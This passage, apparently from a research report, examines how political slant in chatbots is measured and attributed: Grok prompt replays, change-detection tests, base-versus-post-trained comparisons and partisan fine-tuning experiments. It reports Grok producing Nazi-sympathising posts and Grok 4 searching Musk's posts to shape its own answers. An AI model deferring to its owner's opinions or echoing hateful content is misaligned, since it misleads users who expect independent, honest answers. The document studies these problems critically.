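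Two of those lines concern the post that Grok is answering. When a tester sends a survey question on its own, there is no angry thread for the model to imitate, so the same instructions may have very little effect. Web search causes a similar problem, because a tester who replays a July prompt in September cannot reproduce the July conditions with search on or off. With search on, the model finds September's web pages and posts. With search off, it cannot follow an instruction to look for diverse sources.

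The prompt that xAI adopted after the scandal also allowed Grok to ignore a user's restrictions when a political question forces "a certain format or partisan response". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reproduces this instruction. A multiple-choice item forces a format, so replaying the prompt with a survey would partly measure how Grok handles the survey's format.

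The programmer Ian Bicking objected that a system prompt can't fully explain the July posts, because a small edit doesn't make other companies' models express Nazi views. Willison found the point astute. A prompt's effect depends on the model, and xAI's training decisions may have made Grok easier to influence. A replay on Grok alone can't separate the prompt's effect from any such susceptibility.

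### One answer that changed overnight

People often cite one episode as proof that Musk controls Grok's politics. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix the answer by morning. The new answer was "low fertility rates", one of Musk's themes, as Here & Now recounts.

The timing makes an edit plausible, but this is much weaker evidence than the replay. The episode concerns one question, which became famous because Musk complained about the answer and it then changed. Complaints that led to no change would have attracted less attention. A model can also answer an open question differently from one run to the next. If Grok named misinformation in 60% of runs and fertility in 20% without any edit, two runs would show this switch 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.2). Grok could also search X, so it might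 have changed its answer after finding Musk's recent post criticising the first one, even if nobody at xAI had edited the prompt.

A tester could distinguish these explanations by asking the question a few hundred times under each day's prompt, with search off, and comparing how often each threat came up. If the proportions were the same, the published edit would not explain the new answer.

People still often cite single answers as evidence. In early 2026, Musk promoted Grok 4.20 with screenshots comparing its answers with those of rival chatbots, and called it the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" on whether America is on stolen land, according to Fox News. Even if the screenshots accurately show how the products answered, they don't show whether the difference came from training, a prompt or chance variation between runs.

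### Grok's searches for Musk's opinions

A model's answers can also reflect its developer's influence without any instruction in the prompt. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up the opinions of its owner, Elon Musk, before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer to "who do you support" in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The model's visible reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and a remark that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It answered "Israel". Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions* reports that when the data scientist Jeremy Howard ran a similar test, Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and gave the same answer.

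Grok did not consistently search for Musk's views. In another user's run, it searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides despite the one-word limit. AFP found that Grok cited Musk only for certain questions. When asked about the New York mayoral election, it looked at the polls, then at Musk's posts, and wrote that one candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision".

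eWeek reports that a July update instructed Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts, but when Willison got Grok to repeat its system prompt and search instructions, neither mentioned Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, so it searched for Musk's views when asked for its own. xAI later gave much the same explanation.

Replaying Grok's prompts could easily miss the effect of Grok looking up Musk's posts. It can't look them up if search is off, and if search is on, it may do so under both the old and the new prompt, in which case subtracting one score from the other removes the shared effect. Grok's answers could also change because Musk has posted something new, even if the prompt and the weights stay the same.

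xAI added a line telling Grok that its responses must come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). A tester could measure the first remedy by running Grok 4 with and without the new line and counting its searches for Musk. The promised second fix suggests that xAI itself located part of the cause in training. Willison thought there was a good chance that the behaviour was unintended. If so, it was a side effect of xAI's choices, which is the second sense of "deliberate" set out earlier.

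### Detecting changes that nobody announces

A replay requires someone to know that a prompt has changed and to have both versions. Outsiders can look for unannounced changes by putting the same questions to a chatbot at regular intervals and testing whether the answers have shifted. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test for this purpose. It works as follows:

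1. Ask each question several times on two dates, which gives two batches of answers.
2. Use a separate model to convert every answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Average the lists in each batch and calculate how similar the two averages are.
4. For each question, mix the answers from both dates, split them at random into two new batches, and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
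5. Count how often the random batches are at least as dissimilar as the real ones. If this happens less than 5% of the time, report a change.

The random splits show how much two batches would differ if the date didn't matter. Mixing answers only within each question prevents differences between questions from affecting the result.

Kröger and Barkett tried the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4 by adding religious beliefs or belief in a political conspiracy theory to short system prompts. In the conspiracy experiment, they also instructed the model not to mention the belief and asked it about politics in general. They then wrote a version of Grok 4's published prompt with a conservative Christian worldview. Across all the experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 changes and raised five false alarms in 196 comparisons where nothing had changed. It was right in all 50 Grok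 comparisons, but these all used the same altered prompt, so they don't show how well the test would detect other edits.

Regular monitoring would produce more false alarms. With a 5% threshold, a daily test on one topic would report about 18 changes a year even if the company changed nothing, so a long-running monitor needs a stricter threshold. The test also reacts to trivial differences. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that earlier work with the same method detected typing errors in a system prompt. An alarm therefore means only that the answers have changed in some way. A tester still has to score both batches for political slant to find out whether it changed and in which direction.

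Even a confirmed political shift doesn't show whether the company edited the prompt or changed the model's weights. The test records only the answers, and either change can produce the same answers, as can a new search index or a different randomness setting. Kröger and Barkett tested only prompt edits, so their results can't show whether new weights leave a recognisably different pattern.

Grok's behavior in spring 2025 is an example of this ambiguity. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that by April, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The article suggests that xAI may have fine-tuned the model or adjusted the probabilities of its outputs. Different search results could also explain the change.

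Outsiders can narrow down the cause of a shift by monitoring the consumer chatbot and the developer interface at the same time. If only the chatbot changes, the cause is probably its prompt, search or other settings. If both change, new weights become more likely, unless the company has altered hidden instructions that the two products share. When the company publishes its new prompt, outsiders can replay it on the old model to test whether the edit is enough to reproduce the shift. A successful replay wouldn't rule out a change of weights on the same day.

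### The public record by late 2026

xAI's prompt repository outlasted the scandals of 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a listing from about a year after xAI created it, describes files for the chat assistant, for search summaries and for a feature called Grok Explain. This is more than many developers publish, but xAI's omission in July 2025 showed that a public file may differ from the prompt in use. Willison recommended that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

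Outsiders have filled some of the gaps. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website exposed the prompts for several personas, including one instructed to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. *System Prompts Leaks*, an online collection, includes a prompt for Grok 4.2. Such copies can be unreliable. When a user of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, obtained what looked like fragments of its prompt, Willison pointed out that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

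A replay through the developer interface no longer isolates the historical prompt either. In Convovo's October 2026 test, requests to Grok carried hidden text, so a tester who added a historical prompt would be adding it to that text. Even if the hidden text were the same on both sides of the comparison, it could strengthen or weaken the effect of the edit being tested. SpaceXAI has also discontinued Grok 3 and Grok 4, so outsiders can no longer repeat the 2025 replay on the models people were using at the time.

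## Comparing models before and after post-training

Replaying old system prompts can't explain the slant that a chatbot shows without them. Some developers publish both a chatbot and the base model they built it from. Comparing the two is the simplest test of what post-training did. Both models started from the same pretraining text, so a difference in their political scores should come from post-training. In the notation used earlier, C is now all of post-training, and the base model provides S(*p*, without C), which outsiders usually lack.

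Comparing a model before and after post-training only works if the test measures the same thing in both versions. A base model has learned to continue text rather than answer questions, so when given a questionnaire item it may write another item, an argument from an internet forum or nonsense. If post-training teaches it to answer properly, its score can change even if its political slant hasn't.

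### One base model, many voices

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 prompts, including unfinished sentences about politics, to the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster for the American people, and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained model described Medicare for All neutrally and gave arguments on both sides of the abortion debate. Judging by these texts, post-training made the model less partisan.

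Forced-choice tests often suggest the opposite, with base models near neutral and chatbots clearly slanted. Both results could be true of the same pair of models. A base model that sounds conservative on one prompt and progressive on the next can average near neutral, while a chatbot that normally presents both sides has to pick one on a forced-choice test. Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may therefore be an artefact of forced choice. Forced choice can't be the whole explanation, because several audits also found left-leaning answers in ordinary prose.

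Measuring the model's internal activations has the same problem. Tam used a direction in the post-trained model's activations that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from those by Democrats. Along this direction, the 84 prompts covered a range of 1.75 in the base model and only 0.40 in the post-trained one. But Tam warns that the base model's scores can't be read as left or right, because the direction came from the post-trained model.

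### Why incoherent answers look moderate

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. On the Political Compass, the conversational models averaged −3.7 on the economic axis and −4.2 on the social axis. The base models scored close to the centre, and their results were mostly indistinguishable from those produced by random answers.

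These results do not establish that post-training created the lean, because the base models' answers were harder to measure. 42% of the base models' replies were invalid, compared with 11% for the conversational models, even though the prompts pushed them to choose an option. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to match each reply to a permitted answer. In samples that Rozado also labelled by hand, GPT-3.5's labels agreed with the manual ones 93% of the time for conversational models but only 56% of the time for base models.

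A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that a share *q* of a model's answers respond to what the questions mean and the rest are random. If random answers average out to zero, then:

**expected score = *q* × L**

L is the score the model would get if all its answers responded to the questions, and *q* is the share of its answers that do. A base model with L = −4 and *q* = 0.25 scores −1. If post-training raises *q* to 0.95 and leaves L unchanged, the score becomes −3.8. A tester would see a shift of 2.8 points to the left, although the model has only become more likely to answer the questions.

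Rozado similarly warns that the left lean could come from the pretraining text and become visible only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral. Rozado did move a GPT-3.5 model left and right by fine-tuning it on partisan text, but this shows only that post-training can create a lean, not that it created this one. Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive and says the study shouldn't be taken as evidence of deliberate political training.

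Evidence from outside politics suggests that a base model can contain information its answers don't reflect. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations identified almost perfectly whether negated statements were true. Several base models answered poorly about the same statements, and post-training largely fixed this. Political leanings may not work like factual judgments, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that a base model that scores near the center has no lean.

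### Reading probabilities instead of replies

One remedy is to ignore what the base model writes and compare the probabilities it gives to the permitted answers, as some questionnaire testers do. But those answers may get only a tiny share of the model's total probability. In Bladon and Bent's geopolitical test, the base version of Mistral 7B put 0.04% of its probability on the two answer letters when tested in English.

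Small details of the method can also reverse a finding. Bladon and Bent measured how much models favoured China in invented disputes, using log-odds, where zero is neutral and positive numbers favour China. The base version of Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored −0.47. Its chat version scored −0.22 at first, which suggested that post-training had made the model more favourable to China. But the chat version often began its answer with a bracket, as in "(A)", so the researchers had been reading the probabilities one step too early. When they supplied the bracket themselves, the score fell to −0.72, which suggested that post-training had made the model less favourable to China.

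Sakhawat and colleagues compared two Llama 3 models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. For each questionnaire item, they took the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's answer. In the table, which shows some of the results, negative Political Compass scores mean economically left or socially libertarian, depending on the axis, and positive scores on the SapplyValues axis mean culturally progressive.

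| Model | Axis | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Compass, economic | −0.62 | −0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | Compass, social | −4.62 | −1.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | SapplyValues, progressive | 0.00 | +2.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | Compass, economic | −0.49 | −4.24 |
| Llama 3 70B | Compass, social | −4.31 | −2.72 |
| Llama 3 70B | SapplyValues, progressive | −3.12 | +2.81 |

The smaller model's economic score shifted by only 0.37 points. Changing one economic answer by a single step would typically move the score that much, according to the item weights that Debevc and colleagues worked out. The larger model's economic shift of 3.75 points is much harder to dismiss, especially because the model also moved four points to the left on the SapplyValues economic axis.

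On social questions, both models became less libertarian on the Political Compass after post-training but more progressive on SapplyValues. Among the finished chatbots that Sakhawat and colleagues tested, a libertarian score on the first test usually went with a progressive score on the second. The changes in these two models don't fit that pattern, which suggests that at least one of the tests measures something different in the base models.

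An answering habit could explain this result. A base model that tended to prefer "disagree" whatever the propositions meant would look libertarian, because agreement counts as authoritarian on many Political Compass items. The individual answers would show whether this happened. Sakhawat and colleagues fairly describe the comparison as preliminary evidence that instruction tuning may shift political scores.

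### Supplying worked examples

Another remedy is to show the base model what an answer looks like. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) used a voting questionnaire completed by 192 members of the Swiss parliament. Each prompt contained one politician's yes-or-no answers to 60 questions, followed by a new question that the model had to answer. The researchers repeated this for all the politicians, averaged the model's probability of "yes" and subtracted the share of politicians who had said yes. A positive result means the model overestimates agreement.

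The method solved the problem of invalid answers. Without the examples, a base model's ten most likely next words usually included neither "yes" nor "no". With them, the researchers could compare both versions, and found that instruction tuning reversed the direction of some biases. On whether it is best for a child if one parent stays at home full-time, Llama 3.1 70B overestimated agreement by 21 percentage points before instruction tuning and underestimated it by 26.5 afterward.

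Instruction tuning clearly changed the model's answer on stay-at-home parenting, but the underlying probabilities suggest that it moved from near-even to "no", rather than from firm support to opposition. About 30% of the politicians agreed with the statement, so the base model's average probability of "yes" was about 51%, and the tuned model's was about 3%. The base model's bias was positive only because most of the politicians had said no.

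The examples also affect the result. When Haller and colleagues replaced the politicians' answers with random ones, the smaller models' scores remained about as stable under rewording, but some scores changed substantially or even reversed. The order of the examples also mattered, especially which one came last. The base version of OLMo, a fully open model, answered "no" to everything when given all 60 examples but not when given fewer, so its apparent opposition to the statements was partly due to the prompt's length.

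Worked examples also change what the test measures, because the model predicts how a particular politician would answer instead of giving its own answer to a user. The tuned Llama 70B predicted individual politicians' answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 55% for its base version, so some changes in bias may simply reflect better prediction.

Even if both versions give usable answers, the tester has to decide how to count neutral ones. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, tested how models respond to politicians' social media posts. After instruction tuning, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma and from zero to 11.4% for Llama. Suppose a base model gives 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning answers, and its tuned version gives 50 and 30, with 20 neutral. The left leads by 20% of all answers in both cases, but if the tester drops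 the neutral ones, the tuned model's lead rises to 25%.

### Matching a model to its training data

If a model's slant comes from its training text, the text should lean the same way. Ceron and colleagues checked this for OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training data don't overlap. Two language models labelled the sampled documents, and one of them settled disagreements. The "neutral" label included documents unrelated to politics.

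The measured ratio ranged from 1.7 to 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, depending on the dataset. The true ratios may be higher, because in a test on human-labelled news articles, the method found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Counting articles by the known leaning of their news outlets also showed a left skew in the three pretraining datasets checked this way.

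The researchers then measured stances on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. The training data's stance on a policy was the number of documents supporting it minus the number opposing it, divided by the total of both. A model's stance was its average agreement with related policy statements. The researchers gave each model 72 versions of every statement, 30 times each. Averaging so many answers can reveal a weak lean that a single run through a questionnaire would miss.

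The OLMo 3 base model's stances correlated with those in its two pretraining datasets at 0.92 and 0.91. After fine-tuning on examples, the model's correlation with the data for that stage was 0.96. Falcon 2's correlation with its pretraining data was 0.88. Pythia gave many invalid answers, and its correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant. Most of the base models' stances therefore already correlated strongly with their data, which is evidence against the idea that post-training alone creates political slant.

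But the correlations can't show which data caused which stance. The pretraining datasets are very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. If a model correlates at 0.92 with one dataset, and that dataset correlates at 0.96 with a second, the model must correlate at 0.77 or more with the second, even if it never trained on it. A common cause could also produce the match. If environmental protection is popular among people who write online, it is probably also popular among the people who write training examples and rate answers.

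Correlation also doesn't measure the strength of the stances. If post-training doubled all eight of a model's stances, its correlation with any dataset would stay the same. Correlation is therefore useful for finding the direction of a base model's weak answers, but it can't show how much post-training strengthened them. Ceron and colleagues describe their findings as associative rather than causal.

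### Following one model through its stages

Post-training has several stages, and fully open projects such as OLMo publish a checkpoint after each. OLMo 3 is first fine-tuned on examples, then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) to favour the better of two candidate answers, and then trained with reinforcement learning. A tester can compare consecutive checkpoints to find the stage at which a political slant appears or grows.

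Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's political stances pointed in the same direction at every training stage and differed only in strength, so post-training didn't reverse the base model's politics. Any strengthening is harder to interpret because two things changed. The fine-tuning data had a much stronger left skew than the pretraining data, but the model had also become better at answering questions, which would raise *q* and strengthen its measured stances anyway.

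*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used staged checkpoints to track a non-political bias, a preference for harmless options, in two 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo. In the Instruct version, the bias barely changed until DPO and then jumped. The Think version also went through DPO, but its bias stayed near the base model's level. Instruct's DPO data ranked chat responses, while Think's contrasted strong and weak reasoning, so the data probably mattered more than the training method.

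Not every trait follows this pattern. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that a smaller OLMo 2 model's score for social stereotypes hardly changed after the first stage of post-training. The score was 0.591 after that stage, which was fine-tuning on examples, 0.599 after DPO, and 0.594 at the last reinforcement-learning checkpoint listed. A finding about which stage of training introduces one trait may therefore not hold for political slant.

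Finding the stage doesn't reveal the developer's aim either. Post-training can amplify an imbalance of opinions that nobody intended to put in the data, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*

### Comparing companies and countries

Most commercial developers don't publish their base models, so testers often compare finished chatbots from different companies or countries instead. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked two American and two Chinese models to write on 60 political issues related to the United States or China. Their prompts were realistic requests, such as for a letter or a report outline, in both English and Chinese. Each model received 36,000 prompts, and another model rated the stance of every text.

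The table shows the share of texts that were mostly or entirely negative about the issue, two categories that the researchers report separately.

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 18% | 11% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 40% | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% | 15% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 | 27% | 11% | 19% | 30% |

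On average, the American models were more critical on China issues and the Chinese models were more critical on US issues. But country of origin predicted some individual results poorly. In English, DeepSeek was about as critical on China issues as GPT-4o mini. In Chinese, GPT-4o mini was much closer to the two Chinese models than to Llama. Switching to Chinese also made the Chinese models more critical on US issues and the American models slightly less so.

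Lim and Röttger measured the distance between sets of stances on a scale where zero means identical. Changing the language produced an average distance of 0.066, and changing the country of origin produced 0.056. Language mattered slightly more overall, but origin mattered more for many US issues. They say their findings about origin are only descriptive, because they couldn't separate origin from differences in training data. With two models per country, they also can't tell national patterns from differences between individual companies.

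Even without any political intent, two companies' models can differ in:

- the sources, languages and dates of their pretraining text, and how the companies filtered it
- their size and their ability to understand the questions
- their fine-tuning examples, which may include text generated by another company's chatbot
- the people or models that rated their answers, and the instructions for rating
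- their rules about refusing requests and staying neutral
- the laws that their developers have to follow
- their system prompts, search tools and settings for randomness

Comparing each company's chatbot with its base model controls for differences in pretraining. Bladon and Bent did this for seven companies and found that post-training shifted six of the seven models in the direction associated with the developer's country. All three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. If each shift had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight. The pattern is suggestive, but seven companies are too few to establish it.

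Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 is the strongest individual case. Its base version was close to neutral, but its chat version sided with China at odds of about 18 to 1. Both versions put almost all their probability on the permitted answers, so invalid replies can't explain the difference. The chat version also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name over one with an English-sounding name, so its preference didn't depend only on facts about real countries. But when it had to explain its reasoning before answering, the odds fell to about 2 to 1.

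A base model can put probability on a permitted answer even if its choice doesn't respond to the question, and Bladon and Bent accept that their base models may have had preferences that the test didn't reveal. It can also be unclear whether a published base model has already had some post-training. The base version of GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, behaved so differently from the other six base models that the researchers suspect it had already been trained on instruction-style data. If so, the comparison would miss part of what post-training did.

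## Experiments that train models on chosen data

Comparing a chatbot with its base model treats all of post-training as one choice, so it can't show which part of post-training mattered. Researchers who train models themselves can change one thing at a time. They copy a model, train each copy on a different dataset with the same settings, and give all the copies the same political test. C is now the choice of dataset, and they can observe both S(*p*, with C) and S(*p*, without C).

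This design supports a causal conclusion because the researchers decide which data each copy of the model is trained on. Finished chatbots from different companies differ in many ways besides their data, but copies of one model start out identical, so any difference between them after training must come from the data or from chance in the training runs.

### Training on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran an early experiment of this kind on two models that are now very old: RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues a text. The researchers assembled a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning collection from news sites, and another three from Reddit, all of similar size. They removed potentially hateful text, continued each model's pretraining separately on each collection, and gave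 the resulting models the Political Compass Test. For RoBERTa, they left a gap in "I ... with this statement" and compared the model's probabilities for words like "agree" and "disagree".

Training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the text. RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, but most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news changed it by 0.64. Training on more partisan text, or for longer, did not push the scores to the ends of the scale.

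The training affected more than questionnaire answers. Feng and colleagues taught the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same examples for each. On posts targeting Black people, the version trained on left-leaning Reddit scored 89.8 and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 88.0. On posts targeting white people, the right-leaning version did better, scoring 86.9 to the other's 85.1. These differences are small, but a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items can't explain them.

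Rozado used a chat model, GPT-3.5, and much more openly political material. He trained LeftWingGPT on 34,434 pieces of text (7.6 million tokens) from magazines such as *The Atlantic*, books by authors such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and left-leaning answers generated by GPT-3.5. He trained RightWingGPT on 31,848 pieces (6.8 million tokens) from sources such as *National Review* and the economist Thomas Sowell, again with generated answers. Both versions moved in the intended direction on political tests. A third version, DepolarizingGPT, was trained on material meant to combine both perspectives and scored closer to the centre.

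In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) used smaller datasets and two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They took posts from the conservative platform Truth Social and from Democratic-leaning parts of Reddit, then used a larger Llama model to remove low-quality posts and those that didn't fit the intended ideology. Training on unstructured text barely produced the desired shift, so they had the larger model write an instruction for each post, which gave 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. They also had it write pairs of opposing answers for DPO, about 2,800 for the right and 2,300 for the left.

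The researchers trained the models with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights and trains only those. Training on either kind of example moved the models toward the intended side of the Political Compass. GPT-4 also rated their answers to five prompts from 0 (left) to 20 (right), and the right-trained models' scores moved close to 20. But the prompts were directly about the model's ideology, the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and one of them appears twice in the list. The ratings therefore mostly show that a model trained to express partisan opinions will express them when asked.

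*How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?* (Blumenthal, 2024) reports that researchers at the University of Southern California shifted the political slant of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with as few as 100 training examples, and that the shift extended to unrelated topics.

These experiments show that a developer could cheaply train a model to have a political slant, but they don't show that any developer did so. Rozado and PoliTune's researchers chose nearly all their material for its politics, while very little of the OLMo 3 fine-tuning data that Ceron and colleagues sampled leaned left or right. Rozado suggests that the left lean of commercial chatbots could instead be an unintended result of annotators' instructions or prevailing cultural norms. The lean could also have spread when companies trained their models on text generated by ChatGPT.

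### Movie reviews and mathematics

A model's political score can also change after fine-tuning on text that has nothing to do with politics. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four chat models for four tasks. For each task, one copy of the model trained on political text and another on non-political text:

| Task | Non-political data | Political data |
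|---|---|---|
| Classification | Movie reviews | News articles labelled left, centre or right |
| Conversation | General conversations | Voters' conversations with chatbots about politics |
| Answering questions | Mathematics problems | Political questions and answers |
| Summarisation | Scientific papers | Political news |

They gave the original and fine-tuned models the Political Compass Test using the ten opening sentences from Röttger and colleagues and several randomness settings, which produced 2,693 results. Both the wording and the fine-tuning changed the scores. In Gemma and Mistral, the effect of fine-tuning also varied with the wording, an interaction of the kind described earlier.

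The political content seemed to make no difference, and Kamal and colleagues conclude that the scores changed independently of it. Across four models, four tasks and two axes, each kind of data had 32 chances to change a score. The non-political data produced a statistically significant change in 26 cases and the political data in 24.

That conclusion goes too far, because two datasets can both change a score significantly while changing it by very different amounts. The table shows three examples from the economic axis, where all the shifts went in the same direction:

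| Model and task | Shift after non-political data | Shift after political data |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, classification | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Mistral, summarisation | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3, answering questions | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Kamal and colleagues also directly compared training on political conversations with training on general ones. The choice of data clearly mattered for all three models, Gemma, Llama and Falcon, but its effect was inconsistent. On the social axis, 10 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant, in mixed directions. Relative to general conversations, political conversations moved Gemma's and Llama's scores in opposite directions.

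The most likely reason these results differ from PoliTune's is that the political datasets did not consistently favour one side. A model trained to label articles as left, centre or right sees all three kinds and learns to recognise opinions rather than express them. Feng's, Rozado's and Agiza's teams chose text because it favoured one side, but Kamal and colleagues chose theirs because it was about politics, so there was no reason to expect their models to move in a particular direction.

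The training method is a less likely explanation. PoliTune also used LoRA, on Llama 3 8B and a slightly earlier Mistral 7B, and still produced shifts in the intended directions. The Political Compass test can't be the whole explanation, because all four teams used it. But it probably contributed to the shifts after non-political training, because fine-tuning on mathematics or movie reviews can change a model's answering habits, which the test scores as political views.

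Some of the shifts may also be due to chance in training. The 2,693 results came from 32 fine-tuned models and four originals, so most are repeated tests of the same few models. Repeated tests can show that two particular models differ, but not that training again on the same data would produce the same difference. Kamal and colleagues report that training seeds made little difference across three runs of each model on the scientific papers, but they compared the quality of the summaries, not the political scores. Even on quality, Falcon's score for word overlap with the reference summaries varied from 0.20 to 0.48 between seeds.

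A smaller experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gives another reason for caution. Fine-tuning on movie reviews moved the model's score on the social scale, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian, by 3.8 points in one direction when the researchers stored its weights in a compressed form and by 4.1 points in the other direction when they did not. The content of the reviews is very unlikely to have caused both of these large shifts.

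A model fine-tuned on political text therefore needs a comparison model fine-tuned on non-political text, with the same task, format and amount of data. The total change then has two parts:

**total shift = shift from non-political fine-tuning + additional shift from political data**

For Mistral on the classification task, the calculation is 3.3 = 0.4 + 2.9, so most of the shift depended on the political data. On summarisation, it is 2.4 = 4.3 − 1.9. Political news moved Mistral by 2.4 points, but scientific papers moved it by 4.3 points in the same direction. Someone who compared the model trained on political news only with the original model would attribute the 2.4-point shift to political news.

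In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies' political answers differed considerably from the original model's, but they usually resembled each other and had no clear liberal or conservative lean. If Terry had trained only the Southern copy, its changed answers might have looked like an effect of Southern culture.

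Left and right versions of a model can be compared with each other. If fine-tuning itself shifts both versions' scores equally, subtracting one score from the other removes that shift. The opposite movements of LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT are therefore good evidence that partisan content mattered. But without a version fine-tuned on non-political text, they don't show how much of each model's movement came from that content.

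### Slants that arise as side effects

A developer might also create a slant while training for something else. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested this with reward models, which score candidate answers during post-training. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. Three publicly available reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

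Because human preferences can include political ones, the researchers next trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, an open base model, and four datasets of scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and very obvious facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model favoured the left-leaning statements, and larger models usually did so more strongly.

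Political examples in the truthfulness data don't appear to explain the result. The researchers found political content in about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning statements shared a stylistic feature, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model based only on short word sequences reproduced the lean on the dataset of obvious facts, but not on the other three.

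The lean also depended on the topic. The reward models favoured the left most strongly on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions, but tended to favour the right on taxes and the death penalty. Some of this could reflect differences in accuracy, for example if a right-leaning statement about climate change contradicted well-established science. Accuracy seems less likely to explain the lean on labour unions, because a dataset of school science facts would probably not settle whether unions are good for workers.

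Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open. Pythia may have learned from its pretraining text to associate left-leaning statements with reliable sources, and the truthfulness training may then have led it to rate those statements higher. This would fit the argument in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements in a way that sounded more factual. Training the same models to rate the false statements higher would be a useful comparison. If the lean then reversed, the truthfulness training would be a likely cause, but if it stayed, the base model or the test statements would be more likely.

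The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how much a chatbot's politics would shift if it were trained with those scores. The 12 results also share three base models and one set of political statements, so they are weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments. Still, they make it plausible that a company could train for truthfulness and get a political slant that nobody asked for, which would be "deliberate" only in the second sense.

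A later experiment used better comparisons to test side effects in chat models. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from the left, from the right and in a balanced way. The answers were dry and academic, stuck to economics and did not mention parties or politicians. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then asked the copies about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. GPT-4.1 rated their responses from 0 to 1.

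Training on the right-leaning economics answers moved GPT-4.1 an average of 0.186 to the right across these other subjects, and training on the left-leaning answers moved it 0.168 to the left. Its answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. The version trained on balanced answers also ended up to the right of the original, so part of the rightward shift may have happened even without right-leaning answers.

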